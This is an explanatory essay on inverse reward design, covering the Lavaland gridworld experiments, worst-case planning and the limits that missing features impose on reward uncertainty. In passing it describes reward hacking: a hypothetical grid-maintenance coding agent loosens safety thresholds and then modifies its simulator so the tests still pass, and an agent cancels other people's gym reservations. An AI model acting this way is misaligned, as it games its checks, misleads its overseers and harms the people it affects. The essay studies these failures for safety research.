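# Hazards outside the feature space: a limit of inverse reward design

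## How inverse reward design turns a written reward into uncertainty

Many artificial agents choose their actions by maximising a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each possible course of events. A person has to write that rule or supply the data behind it, and can forget to mention things that matter. *Inverse Reward Design*, a 2017 paper by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a method of the same name to reduce harm from such omissions. An agent using the method treats the rule as evidence about what its author wants, given the setting she had in mind when she wrote it, and plans cautiously where that evidence leaves her wishes unclear.

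### The literal genie

Stories about badly worded wishes describe the same kind of harm. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) defines the genie in these stories as one that grants exactly the words of a wish, which the wisher then regrets. In a well-known modern version, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an "Outcome Pump", a mindless device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't accept English, so the owner selects her from a photograph and defines the goal as her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air, which scores very well because it moves her away from the centre. If the owner forbids explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck instead.

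Each patch rules out one way of reaching the goal but leaves others available, because the owner has stated almost none of the things he values, such as her life, her health, her peace of mind, and the other people in the street. Yudkowsky concludes that a wish is safe only if it includes all of human morality. In a May 2024 note, he adds that the essay is about how much information human values contain, and that he never meant it to show that a very capable AI could not understand them.

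A literal-genie failure is harm done by fulfilling a stated objective exactly while ignoring what its author left unsaid. *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) separates two forms. An agent may read the request too literally, as when someone asks for coffee and the agent buys a coffee plantation. Or it may do exactly the intended task but harm other people or things in the process. Schneier and Raghavan's companion essay mentions an agent, reported in August 2026, that got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. A forgotten hazard falls under what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call negative side effects, where the reward omits something important and the agent does damage there. They similarly distinguish these from reward hacking, as when a vacuum cleaner ejects dust in order to collect it again.

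Better optimisation does not fix failures of this sort. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts them with cases in which an algorithm performs badly, such as a vision system that misses an obstacle, where more capability helps. When the stated goal is faulty, a more capable system exploits the gap between the stated and the intended goal more effectively, and its owners are more likely to deploy it where the gap matters. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, say that human preferences are too complex to codify, but they also observe that most published examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically repair them by changing the objective. Somebody has to notice the failure before it does serious damage for such a repair to work, and inverse reward design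 is meant for cases where nobody has.

### Alice's robot

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain their method through an engineer, Alice, who is building a robot called Rob to travel to a target location. Alice expects lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function that favours reaching the target quickly and avoiding grass where possible. Rob behaves well when she tests it. Later, Rob works somewhere else and encounters lava. The shortest route to the target runs through the lava, and Alice's reward function doesn't penalise crossing it.

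To reason about this case one needs some vocabulary. A trajectory, written ξ, is one complete run of the robot: the sequence of states it passes through and the actions it takes. A feature is a measured property of a state or a trajectory, such as the number of grass cells crossed, and φ(ξ) stands for the list of all feature values for the trajectory ξ. The full set of features available to the agent's reward functions is its feature space. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work with linear rewards, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results:

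reward of ξ = w·φ(ξ) = (grass weight × grass cells) + (dirt weight × dirt cells) + …

The weights w determine how much each feature adds to or subtracts from the reward. Once the features are fixed, choosing a reward function means choosing w.

The reward function Alice writes down is the proxy reward. The true reward, with weights w*, would express what she wants everywhere, including in situations she never imagined. At best she has it in her head, and no one has it as a formula. Alice wrote and tested the proxy for the training environment, which contains grass and dirt. Rob later acts in the deployment environment, which also contains lava. An agent that simply maximises the proxy treats it as the true reward and treats the deployment environment as if it were the training environment.

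In the simplest version of the experiment, Rob's sensors report lava as a separate feature, even though Alice never considered it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic, since it gives Rob a detector for something nobody planned for, and they also ran harder trials without one. The explanation below uses the simple version.

### What a written reward is evidence of

Pragmatics is the part of meaning that depends on the situation and on what the speaker might have said instead. People rely on it to understand incomplete instructions. For example, a listener who hears "some of the apples are red" usually gathers that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present inverse reward design as pragmatics for reward functions, where the designer is the speaker and the reward is the sentence. The agent infers which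 intentions would have led a reasonably competent designer, working in that particular training environment, to write this reward.

Inverse reward design assumes that a designer is likely to choose a proxy reward to the extent that it produces behaviour in the training environment that is good by the true reward. Alice tries out weights until the robot does what she wants on her test site, rather than transcribing her values. Hadfield-Menell gave a more industrial example in an interview with Daniel Filan (2021) on the *AI X-risk Research Podcast*. A company that makes household robots builds a warehouse full of mock living rooms and hires roboticists to adjust the incentives until the robots tidy the rooms properly. The resulting reward is well adapted to the warehouse, but it may carry no information about homes unlike the mock ones.

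Written as a formula, the assumption becomes a likelihood, the probability that Alice would write a given proxy if her true weights were w*:

P(proxy | w*) ∝ exp(β E[w*·φ(ξ)])

The expectation E averages over the trajectories that Rob would follow in the training environment if it ran on the proxy. So the two reward functions enter the formula in different roles. The proxy settles what Rob does there, and the true weights settle how good those doings are. (For Rob's behaviour the formula borrows a standard model in which a trajectory's probability rises exponentially with its proxy reward, so that Rob mostly picks the best trajectory and sometimes a slightly worse one.)

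β measures how good a designer the agent assumes Alice to be. If one proxy leads to behaviour worth one unit more to her than another, she is e^β times as likely to write the better one, which is about 2.7 times when β is 1 and about 148 times when β is 5. When β is 0, she writes proxies at random, and the agent learns nothing from her choice. When β is large, she hardly ever chooses a proxy that does worse than an available alternative, so the agent can draw strong conclusions from her choice.

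Bayes' rule then turns the likelihood round. The agent starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the true weights before it has seen anything, and multiplies it by the likelihood of the proxy it received. Let F(proxy) stand for the average feature totals that the proxy produces in training: so many grass cells, so many dirt cells. Then

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·F(proxy)) / Z(w)

This distribution over true rewards, given the proxy and the training environment, is the posterior. The divisor Z(w) sums exp(β w·F) over every proxy that Alice could have written. We divide by it because a high score for Alice's proxy is weak evidence for w if every other proxy would have scored as high. For example, if a candidate w gives large rewards to all trajectories alike, Alice's proxy scores highly under w, but so does any other proxy, and dividing by Z(w) cancels the shared high score.

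Z(w) also makes the calculation hard. Each of its terms requires solving a planning problem to find how Rob would behave under a different proxy, and there may be infinitely many proxies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One computes the terms for a finite sample of proxies. The other replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories, which turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique that infers a person's reward function from demonstrations of her behaviour. Under this approximation, the agent infers the reward as though it had watched β expert demonstrations, each with the feature totals F(proxy). The more skilled the agent assumes Alice to be, the larger β is.

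The set of candidates for the true reward can differ from the set of proxies a designer might write. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) makes this explicit, assuming only that there is a prior over the candidates and that it is feasible to approximate the posterior. A designer may therefore write a short, crude reward while the agent considers much richer ones. However, the posterior cannot give any probability to a reward that the prior left out.

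### Why the lava weight does not move

Different proxies send Rob over more or less grass in training, so Alice's choice of one that keeps Rob on the paths is evidence that she dislikes having the lawn crossed. The posterior for the grass weight therefore shifts and narrows.

The training environment contains no lava, so Rob would have crossed zero lava cells there whatever proxy Alice had written. The lava entry of F is therefore zero for every proxy, and the lava weight drops out of the product w·F and of each term of Z(w). This makes the likelihood the same whether the true lava weight is −100, 0 or +100. If the prior treats the weights as independent of one another, the posterior for the lava weight is exactly its prior.

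Raising β, which represents Alice's competence, doesn't change the estimate of the lava weight, because β multiplies a quantity that doesn't include that weight. What she wrote about lava doesn't help either. Under the assumption above, an explicit zero for lava in her formula doesn't mean that lava is harmless, as a literal reader would think, because a proxy with −100 in the same place would have produced identical behaviour on the test site and Alice would have had no reason to prefer either.

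In the apples example, the listener can infer something from the speaker's not saying "all", because that word would have changed what the listener understood. The missing lava penalty is not informative in this way, because including it would have changed nothing Alice could observe. Hadfield-Menell told Filan much the same thing, that changing the value of lava would not have changed the robot's behaviour during development, so there is no reason to expect that the designer thought hard about it.

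Real designers may not be so uninformative. In the same interview, Hadfield-Menell acknowledged that they do not choose their test sites at random and tend to include what they think matters. If so, the absence of lava from the site is weak evidence, perhaps that Alice thought lava was irrelevant or that she never thought of it. The basic model takes the training environment as given and does not distinguish between these explanations.

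### From uncertainty to a cautious plan

Whether Rob avoids the lava depends on how Rob uses the posterior, as well as on how wide it is. Maximising expected reward, the usual recommendation of decision theory, helps little here. With linear rewards, the average of w·φ(ξ) over the posterior equals the average w times φ(ξ), so an agent that maximises expected reward behaves exactly as if it were certain of the mean reward function. If the prior for the lava weight centres on zero, so does the posterior, and the agent gives lava no penalty.

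Planning with the mean is acceptable for some purposes. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) do so in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, where they use nearly the same model of the designer to combine several proxies, each written for a different environment. For a hazard absent from training, planning with the mean amounts to betting that things nobody considered are neutral on average. Hadfield-Menell granted to Filan that this bet is not foolish given the robot's information, since the red cells might be a magic carpet that carries it straight to the target.

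The 2017 paper uses risk-averse planning in place of the average. The agent draws a finite set of weights from the posterior, scores each trajectory by the least favourable of them, and picks the trajectory whose worst score is highest:

chosen ξ = the trajectory that maximises the minimum of w·φ(ξ) over the sampled w

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists variants that take the minimum state by state or compare each reward with a baseline. The choice among them affects what the agent falls back on.

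An invented example shows the difference between the two ways of planning. Rob can reach its target by a direct route of 4 steps, one of which crosses lava, or by a detour of 8 steps with no lava. Each step costs 0.1, and all the candidate rewards agree on that. Training contained no lava, so the lava weight keeps its prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The detour is worth −0.8 under every candidate. The direct route is worth −0.4 plus the lava weight, whatever that is. Suppose the agent draws three samples:

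| Sampled lava weight | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| +1.8 | +1.4 | −0.8 |
| +0.7 | +0.3 | −0.8 |
| −2.5 | −2.9 | −0.8 |
| Average | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Worst case | −2.9 | −0.8 |

A planner that maximizes the average reward scores the direct route at −0.4 and the detour at −0.8, so Rob drives into the lava to save four steps. A planner that maximizes the worst-case reward scores the direct route at −2.9 and the detour at −0.8, so Rob takes the detour. Both planners have the same posterior and the same map. A lowest draw of −2.5 would be unlikely in a sample of three, but is about what one should expect in a sample of a hundred.

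Rob avoids the lava if at least one sampled lava weight is below −0.4, where the penalty for the lava step equals the penalty for the four steps it saves. A standard normal variable falls below that value about a third of the time. In roughly 1.5% of cases, none of ten independent draws would fall below it, and Rob would take the direct route despite its cautious rule.

The average planner would also make the detour if the prior for unfamiliar terrain had a mean below −0.4. Caution could therefore come from a prior that treats surprises as usually bad. Hadfield-Menell discussed this option with Filan and noted that such a prior needs a long tail on the harmful side only, because in a symmetrical prior the possible miracles and disasters cancel out. He regards risk aversion as a way to use the same background knowledge, that some failures are catastrophic, without having to specify the shape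 of the tail. That is a practical argument, and it does not show that an ideally rational agent would plan for the worst case. Besides planning cautiously, an agent with a posterior can ask about what it is unsure of. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, remarks that the tale of King Midas could have ended well if the genie had been unsure of the king's wishes and had asked whether he meant even his food.

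The calculation for Rob depended on a feature that separates lava from dirt and on at least one sampled reward under which the lava route scored below the detour. Rob can tell the two routes apart only by length if the feature is missing, and planning for the worst case leads to the same route as planning for the average if no sampled reward scores the lava route lower. What protection does uncertainty about the reward give when an agent has no feature for the danger, or when the harmful route ranks first under every reward that fits the training evidence?

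## The case that reward uncertainty covers forgotten hazards

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report encouraging results for an agent that has no feature for the danger. They tested inverse reward design in a small simulated world containing lava, a hazard the designer had forgotten. In half of the tests, the robot also had no lava detector.

### What Alice does not have to foresee

As the previous section showed, Rob's driving on Alice's test site fits her reward and one that also penalises lava heavily equally well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that Rob should treat the two rewards as equally likely, whichever one Alice wrote down. Strictly, this holds only if the prior made them equally likely, because the training evidence doesn't change their relative odds.

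The same argument applies to hazards other than lava. Rewards that penalise driving over wet cement or a neighbour's flower bed also agree with Alice's reward on a site that has neither, so they remain candidates even if nobody thought of them, as long as Rob's features can express them. This makes Alice's job smaller. As Hadfield-Menell puts it in his thesis, she has to specify correct incentives for only one decision problem. If Rob took her reward literally, she would need correct incentives for every situation Rob might meet.

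Rob's training environment determines which terrain it is unsure about. If Rob were equally unsure about all terrain, it would have no more reason to trust a dirt path than a lava field. Because it is less sure about terrain that was absent from training, worst-case planning gives it a reason to avoid that terrain, even without a novelty detector.

Hadfield-Menell proves in his thesis that, under general conditions, optimising a fixed objective that omits part of what a person values leads to arbitrarily large losses for that person. He presents a distribution over rewards in a richer space as a way around the assumptions behind this kind of result, because the distribution is not a fixed objective and can include terms the designer did not write.

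Hadfield-Menell also thinks the model fits many examples in the wider research on side effects. In these examples, a reward typically looks reasonable but turns out to overlook some harm. He told Filan that he mentally translates such cases into a simpler environment where the harmful act was impossible and the reward worked well. On this view, a reward is reasonable if it leads to good behaviour in the environment its designer had in mind, and the overlooked harm was absent from that environment.

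### Lavaland with terrain indicators

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their test world Lavaland. It is a gridworld, a map of square cells on which the robot moves one cell at a time north, south, east or west. Each cell is target, grass, dirt or lava. The true reward favours reaching the target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava.

They generated maps at random, favouring layouts in which neighbouring cells matched and penalising departures from a set mix of terrains. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass, which kept the ratio of dirt to grass the same. One agent maximised the proxy literally. Two others inferred a posterior, each using one of the two approximations described earlier, and planned for the worst case.

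The outcome was the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell. This measure doesn't depend on whether the robot reached the target, so a robot that never moved would get a perfect score.

| Test | What the agent perceives | Source of the proxy | How lava misleads a literal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect | One indicator for each terrain, including lava | Random draw | Training never checked the lava weight |
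| Reward hacking | Indicators for grass, dirt and target from each of two sensors | Random draw | One sensor registers lava as target |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell | Regression on sample cells | Lava gets an arbitrary score |
| Classifier outputs | 50 numbers per cell | Values attached to a classifier's labels | The classifier may label lava as target |

The side-effect test is the case from the previous section. The reward-hacking test imitates a boat-racing game in which points normally went with winning, until an agent found it could collect them by looping in place without finishing the race. The Lavaland version has two sensors, A and B, which always agree on the training map, and the proxy uses only sensor A. On the test map, sensor A reads lava as target, while sensor B reads it as grass. A literal agent heads for the lava if the lava is closer than the real target.

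A reward that used sensor B would have produced the same training behaviour, so the posterior includes it too. Suppose that a target is worth +1 and grass −0.2. A lava cell is then worth +1 if the true reward depends on sensor A and −0.2 if it depends on sensor B, while the real target is worth +1 in both cases. The worst-case planner therefore goes to the real target, on which the sensors agree.

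In both tests, inference with cautious planning reduced the share of runs that entered lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the method as reliable in these simple problems, but they report the shares only as bars in a chart. In the version of the chart in Hadfield-Menell's thesis, the scale runs to 0.4 for the tests with indicators and to 0.8 for the others. The published results therefore rank the methods clearly but show the size of the differences only roughly.

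The results also depended on the planner. Before the main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared six versions of worst-case planning, and the largest difference came from whether the agent applied the worst case to the whole route or to each step separately. In an invented example, a route crosses one cell of lava and one of ice, both new to the agent, which has drawn two candidate rewards. One gives lava −2 and ice +2, and the other gives the reverse. The route totals 0 under either reward, so a planner that applies the worst case to the whole route does not penalize it. A planner that takes the worst value for each cell scores it at −4.

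When the planner evaluates whole routes, a single sampled reward has to assign low values to every new terrain at once, and a small sample may not contain one that does. Planning step by step was much more robust. The best performer was chosen in a preliminary comparison that used the features of the two indicator tests, so the results on those tests come from a planner already known to suit their features. The choice of reference point, the outcome to which all candidate rewards assign the same value, also made a substantial difference.

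### Lava without an indicator

In the other two tests, Rob has no indicator for any terrain. For each cell, it instead observes 50 numbers drawn from a multivariate Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, whose centre and spread depend on the terrain. The terrain itself is latent, meaning that Rob never observes it directly. Alice intends rewards of +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and has forgotten that lava might exist.

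Alice can write her reward in terms of raw observations or classifier features. For raw observations, she collects 1,000 samples of grass, dirt and target, assigns each its intended value, and fits a linear regression. This gives her 50 weights that bring the weighted sum of the readings as close as possible to the intended values. For classifier features, she builds a classifier that sorts cells into grass, dirt and target, and assigns her three values to its labels.

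The regression also gives lava an arbitrary score, because its training data contained no lava. A literal agent seeks high scores, so it is likely to enter lava wherever the score happens to be high. The agents that used inference largely avoided lava. Their results with raw observations were essentially the same as in the indicator tests.

A smaller invented example, with four readings per cell in place of 50, shows how this can happen. Dirt reads about (1, 0, 0, 0), grass (0, 1, 0, 0) and target (0, 0, 1, 0). The fourth reading is close to zero on everything Alice sampled, so her regression gives it a weight of about zero. Lava reads (0, 0, 1, 2). It looks like a target on the first three readings and unlike anything familiar on the fourth. Because the fourth weight made no difference in training, its posterior is close to its prior:

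| Weight on the fourth reading | Dirt | Target | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Alice's proxy) | +0.1 | +1 | +1 |
| +0.7 | +0.1 | +1 | +2.4 |
| −1.6 | +0.1 | +1 | −2.2 |
| Worst case | +0.1 | +1 | −2.2 |

A literal agent cannot tell the lava from a target, but a cautious agent avoids the lava even though neither Alice nor Rob has a concept of it.

With 50 readings per cell, the average readings of three familiar terrains can settle at most three combinations of the 50 weights, and the other 47 stay close to the prior. The value of lava is therefore uncertain unless its average readings are a weighted sum of the other three terrains' averages. Individual Lavaland cells also vary around their terrain's average, so the value of a single dirt cell is somewhat uncertain too. Lava stands out only if it differs from familiar terrain by more than familiar cells differ from one another.

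Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that the agent avoided lava without an indicator for it, meaning that nobody had built a lava detector. The simulation still gave lava its own distribution of readings, so a reward could penalise lava by putting weight on those readings. In their explanation, rewards that implicitly penalise lava are as likely as the one Alice specified. If lava had produced the same distribution of readings as dirt, no choice of 50 weights could have separated the two.

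### Why classifier outputs did worse

All the methods entered lava markedly more often when Alice defined her reward in terms of a classifier's outputs. For the literal agent, this happens because the classifier has only three labels, so it must label lava as grass, dirt or target. A lava cell labelled as target is worth +1, ten times as much as dirt, and attracts the robot. One such mistake on a map can be enough to lead the robot into lava. If each map had five lava cells and the classifier independently labelled each cell as target with a probability of one third (both numbers are invented), 87% of maps would contain at least one false target.

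The agents that use inference can still use the trace of lava, because they look for a reward that is linear in the 50 raw readings. Their problem is that the training behaviour they have to explain comes from a robot that planned on classified terrain, and a classifier's labels are not a linear function of the readings. A cell just inside the boundary for "target" gets the full +1, while a nearly identical cell just outside it might get +0.1. No weighted sum of the readings reproduces such jumps exactly. The agents have to find a linear reward that roughly matches the behaviour and also work out how uncertain that reward is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that finding the reward is considerably easier when the proxy is already linear in the readings. They offer this as an interpretation of the result and report no separate test of it.

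The method did worst on the classifier test, which is also the test closest to the story that "Inverse Reward Design" uses to introduce the method. In that story, Alice trains a perception system to recognise her terrain types and defines the reward on its predictions. When Rob meets lava, the system produces a meaningless classification and the reward becomes arbitrary. The good result with raw observations depends on a designer who skips the classifier and fits her reward directly to the sensor readings.

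### The prior and the designer's mistakes

The argument from Alice's test site shows that the training evidence cannot rule out a lava penalty, but the prior must already include one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their method cannot perform well unless the prior places weight on the true reward or a reasonable approximation to it. They doubt that a Lavaland with terrain encoded as colour values would meet this condition.

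The prior also determines how cautious Rob is about anything absent from training. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the team used a Gaussian prior "because we're being lazy" and should have looked for one with the long harmful tail described earlier.

Another weakness is how the method models Alice's mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use what they call a relatively simple error model, which in effect treats a designer's mistakes as independent random noise around a good choice. But real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly. Someone who always forgets about pets will leave them out of every reward she writes, and random noise describes that habit poorly. The researchers planned to study systematic errors and to run experiments with people. No person wrote a reward in the Lavaland tests; the proxies were drawn at random in the indicator tests and came from the three fixed values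 in the others.

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper, published three reviews of the submitted draft. One reviewer recommended acceptance and found the toy problems suitable as illustrations, but wanted to see the method applied to a real-world task with a reward obtained from a human. Another asked what to do about the prior, but conceded that no answer would be universal. The published paper explains what the prior must contain but gives no procedure for choosing one. The third reviewer asked what the error bars in the results chart represent, which the published caption does not explain.

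The method is also hard to scale. Its inference has to solve planning problems explicitly, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a bottleneck. In the 2021 interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell said that building this kind of uncertainty into current systems would not meaningfully reduce existential risk on its own, because Bayesian inference was not yet good enough to track the uncertainty that a truly advanced system would need.

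### Tests since 2017

Later work partly met the request for human designers. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* had participants write rewards for gridworld navigation, either for one map at a time or for all the maps together. According to Hadfield-Menell's thesis, the researchers showed participants the route that a known true reward produces, asked them for a reward that would lead to the same behaviour on five maps, and measured how much true reward the resulting plans lost on 100 new maps. This puts real people in Alice's position, but the plans followed the posterior average, so the study did not test whether cautious planning avoids a forgotten hazard. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* combines the inference with cautious planning, but in a gridworld of only 12 by 12 cells.

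Searches found no replication of Lavaland or larger test of the method from 2025 or 2026. Two papers from 2026 come close. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites inverse reward design as earlier work and also avoids relying on a single reward. It trains an agent against a set of plausible rewards, but it defines that set as the rewards sufficiently correlated with the true one, without considering what a designer would have written in a particular training environment.

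*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a small example of the planning step, with rewards inferred from demonstrations. The agent is nearly certain of the reward of every tile in a grid except one, whose prior has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. The faster route to the goal crosses that tile. An agent that plans with the average reward values this shortcut at 8.0 and the way round at 5.2, so it takes the shortcut. If the agent subtracts two standard deviations from the average, the shortcut's value falls to 2.7 and the agent goes round. This illustrates what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue, that planning with the average ignores the uncertainty in the posterior. They did not test this in Lavaland, where every agent with a posterior planned for the worst case. However, the uncertain tile has its own entry in the agent's reward, as lava did in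 the tests with indicators.

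## The case that uncertainty cannot cover what the features leave out

In every Lavaland test, lava differed from dirt in the data available to Rob, through an indicator, a second sensor, or an unusual mix of raw readings. Without such a difference, Rob can still be very unsure what Alice wants, but none of that uncertainty distinguishes lava from dirt. An agent computes rewards from features, so terrains with identical features get the same reward, and neither a wider prior nor a more cautious planner changes this.

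### Two routes with the same features

To choose between two trajectories, an agent needs only the difference between their rewards. Write Δφ for the difference between their feature lists. Under the weights w, the first trajectory beats the second by w·Δφ. The agent doesn't know w, but its posterior has a covariance Σ, a table that records how uncertain each weight is and how the weights vary together. The standard deviation of the reward difference, which measures how much the candidate rewards disagree about it, is then

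spread = √(Δφᵀ Σ Δφ)

If the two trajectories differ in only one feature, the spread is the size of that difference times the standard deviation of the feature's weight.

In the earlier invented example, the direct route is four steps shorter than the detour and crosses one lava cell, and all candidates agree that a step costs 0.1. The spread depends on whether Rob has a feature for lava:

| Rob's features | Standard deviation of the lava weight | Average advantage of the direct route | Spread |
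|---|---|---|---|
| Steps and lava | 1 | +0.4 | 1 |
| Steps and lava | 10 | +0.4 | 10 |
| Steps only | (no such weight) | +0.4 | 0 |

With steps as the only feature, every candidate favours the direct route by exactly 0.4. Rob takes it, however many rewards it samples.

If the two routes were also equally long, Δφ would be a list of zeros, so w·Δφ would be zero for every w, including weights that the posterior rules out. Planning step by step doesn't help, because a lava cell with the features of dirt has the same worst value as a dirt cell. A more flexible reward formula doesn't help either, since any function of the features returns the same number for the same input. An agent that asks for help when its candidate rewards disagree wouldn't ask here, because they would all rate the two routes equally.

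The formula also gives a small spread when the features do differ but training has already determined the relevant weights, as with the penalty for each step. The spread alone therefore doesn't show whether the agent has good evidence about a new situation or its features fail to capture what is new about it.

### Where the hazard gets lost

An inexpressible hazard is a danger that no reward in the agent's set can penalise properly, because the features do not separate it from safe things. The information needed to tell them apart can be missing from the sensor readings, lost when software turns the readings into features, or present in the features in a form that the reward formula cannot use.

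Suppose Rob's camera registers a red glow, but a classifier gives each cell one of three labels, and Rob's candidate rewards depend only on the labels. A lava cell labelled as dirt then has exactly the features of dirt. This differs from Lavaland's classifier test, where only Alice's proxy used the labels and Rob's candidates still used the raw readings. Marklund and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case, in which a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce the number of outages, then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. The agent can see the thresholds, but no reweighting of outages and test results would distinguish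 a well-protected grid from one whose protection the agent has disabled.

Better software cannot recover a danger that leaves no trace in the sensor readings. Snow over solid ground and snow over thin ice may look identical to a camera. Rob would need another sensor, or information from a source such as a map or a person who knows the pond. Often the trace will be faint rather than absent. The average readings for thin ice may differ slightly from those for solid ground. The spread is then small but not zero, and ordinary variation between cells can hide it.

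The reward formula can also be the obstacle. Suppose that a cleaning robot has one feature for using product A and another for using product B. Each is safe alone, but together they give off a toxic gas. Under any linear reward,

reward(both) = reward(A alone) + reward(B alone) − reward(neither)

If using neither product is worth 0 and using either alone is worth +1, using both must be worth +2, although its true value might be −10. The features of the dangerous act differ from those of the safe ones, so Δφ isn't zero. But training on jobs that use one product at a time leaves little uncertainty about either weight. If the weights have independent standard deviations of 0.1, the standard deviation for using both products rather than neither is only about 0.14. A planner that subtracts two standard deviations still scores the toxic mixture at about +1.7. If there were a third feature for using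 both products at once, training would not have tested its weight, and the robot would have had a reason for caution.

### Lava in three colours

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not work through the colour-coded Lavaland that they doubted their method could handle. Some invented red, green and blue values show what can happen:

| Terrain | Red, green, blue | Value Alice intends | Value under the weights that fit |
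|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Grass | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Target | 1, 1, 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Lava | 1, 0, 0 | Very low | +0.5 |

The three familiar terrains give three equations in three unknown weights, and only the weights (0.5, 0.5, −3) satisfy them. These weights give pure red lava a score of +0.5, five times that of dirt. Pure red equals 2.5 times the colour of dirt minus 1.25 times the colour of grass, so every linear reward must value lava at 2.5 times the value of dirt minus 1.25 times the value of grass, which means that lava scores higher the more Alice dislikes grass.

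Inverse reward design rarely has such exact values, because it learns from the behaviour a proxy produces. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that models of this kind cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by an added constant. Suppose all routes on Alice's test site take the same number of steps. Lowering the value of every familiar terrain by 2 then leaves Rob's behaviour there unchanged. Dirt is now worth −1.9, grass −2.2 and the target −1, and the weights that fit are (−2, 1, −12). Under those weights, lava is worth −2, slightly less than dirt, so a planner that samples this reward has a small incentive to go round the lava.

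But this is only a small reason. To put lava 10 below dirt in the same way, a candidate would have to lower every familiar terrain by about 42 and give blue a weight of about −190. Under a prior where weights are typically around 1, such a candidate is practically impossible. If Alice's site had routes of different lengths, Rob's behaviour would also reveal the missing constant. Further evidence about dirt and grass would then make Rob surer of a wrong value for lava, whereas it would not reduce his doubt about lava if lava had its own weight.

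The 50 readings per cell in the harder Lavaland tests left much more room for doubt. How much depends on the ratio of familiar terrains to readings. If the terrains' average readings point in unrelated directions, weighted sums of *k* familiar terrains' averages reproduce about *k*/*n* of the squared length of a new terrain's readings, where *n* is the number of readings per cell.

| Readings per cell | Familiar terrains | Share of a new terrain left open |
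|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 3 | 0% |
| 50 | 3 | 94% |
| 50 | 40 | 20% |

The standard deviation of the new terrain's value shrinks in proportion to the square root of this share. With 50 readings and three familiar terrains, Rob keeps about 97% of the uncertainty it had before training. With 40 familiar terrains, it keeps about 45%. So when a designer tests on more varied ground, Rob learns more about what she wants but becomes less cautious about whatever she missed.

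The assumption of unrelated directions favours the method, because many real sensor readings rise and fall together, as neighbouring pixels do. Fifty such readings may carry no more independent information than a handful. The good Lavaland result with raw readings depends partly on a favourable ratio of readings to terrains, which would be risky to expect elsewhere.

### The price of an omitted attribute

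An agent whose features leave out a danger might still do little harm if nothing pushed it towards that danger. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes conditions under which optimisation does push it that way.

In their model, L attributes describe the state of the world, and a person values more of each. The agent's objective includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. A resource constraint connects all the attributes, so lowering any one of them frees resources for the others. Each attribute has a minimum value. The agent keeps changing the world to raise its objective until it reaches the highest attainable value, or indefinitely if there is none.

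If this process settles in a final state, every attribute the agent's objective leaves out is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the agent could lower one of them a little more, spend the freed resources on an attribute its objective mentions, and score higher. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that such a state need not be bad, or even worse than the alternatives. Whether it is depends on how low those values are and on what the person loses when the attributes reach them.

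Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. Limited attention and screen space keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. Suppose (the starting values are invented) that revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16, and that no attribute can fall below 0. As the system shifts attention towards the two attributes in the objective, the total can rise to 20, when all four equal 5. But full optimisation brings those two to about 7.1 each and the others to 0, for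 a total of about 14. In their own plots, the total also rises, levels off and then falls, and the system ends up with a loss whichever pair of attributes the objective includes.

The loss in this example is modest because the floors are at 0. The main theorem gives the condition for losses of any size. For every level of utility, the set of attainable states that reach it must be compact, which here means that no attribute can rise or fall without limit within that set. Roughly, unlimited amounts of one thing cannot compensate people for unlimited losses of another. If the condition holds, then for any level of utility, however low, a low enough floor for an unmentioned attribute guarantees that full optimisation ends at or below that level. If it fails, an agent can pursue some incomplete objective to the limit while the person's utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

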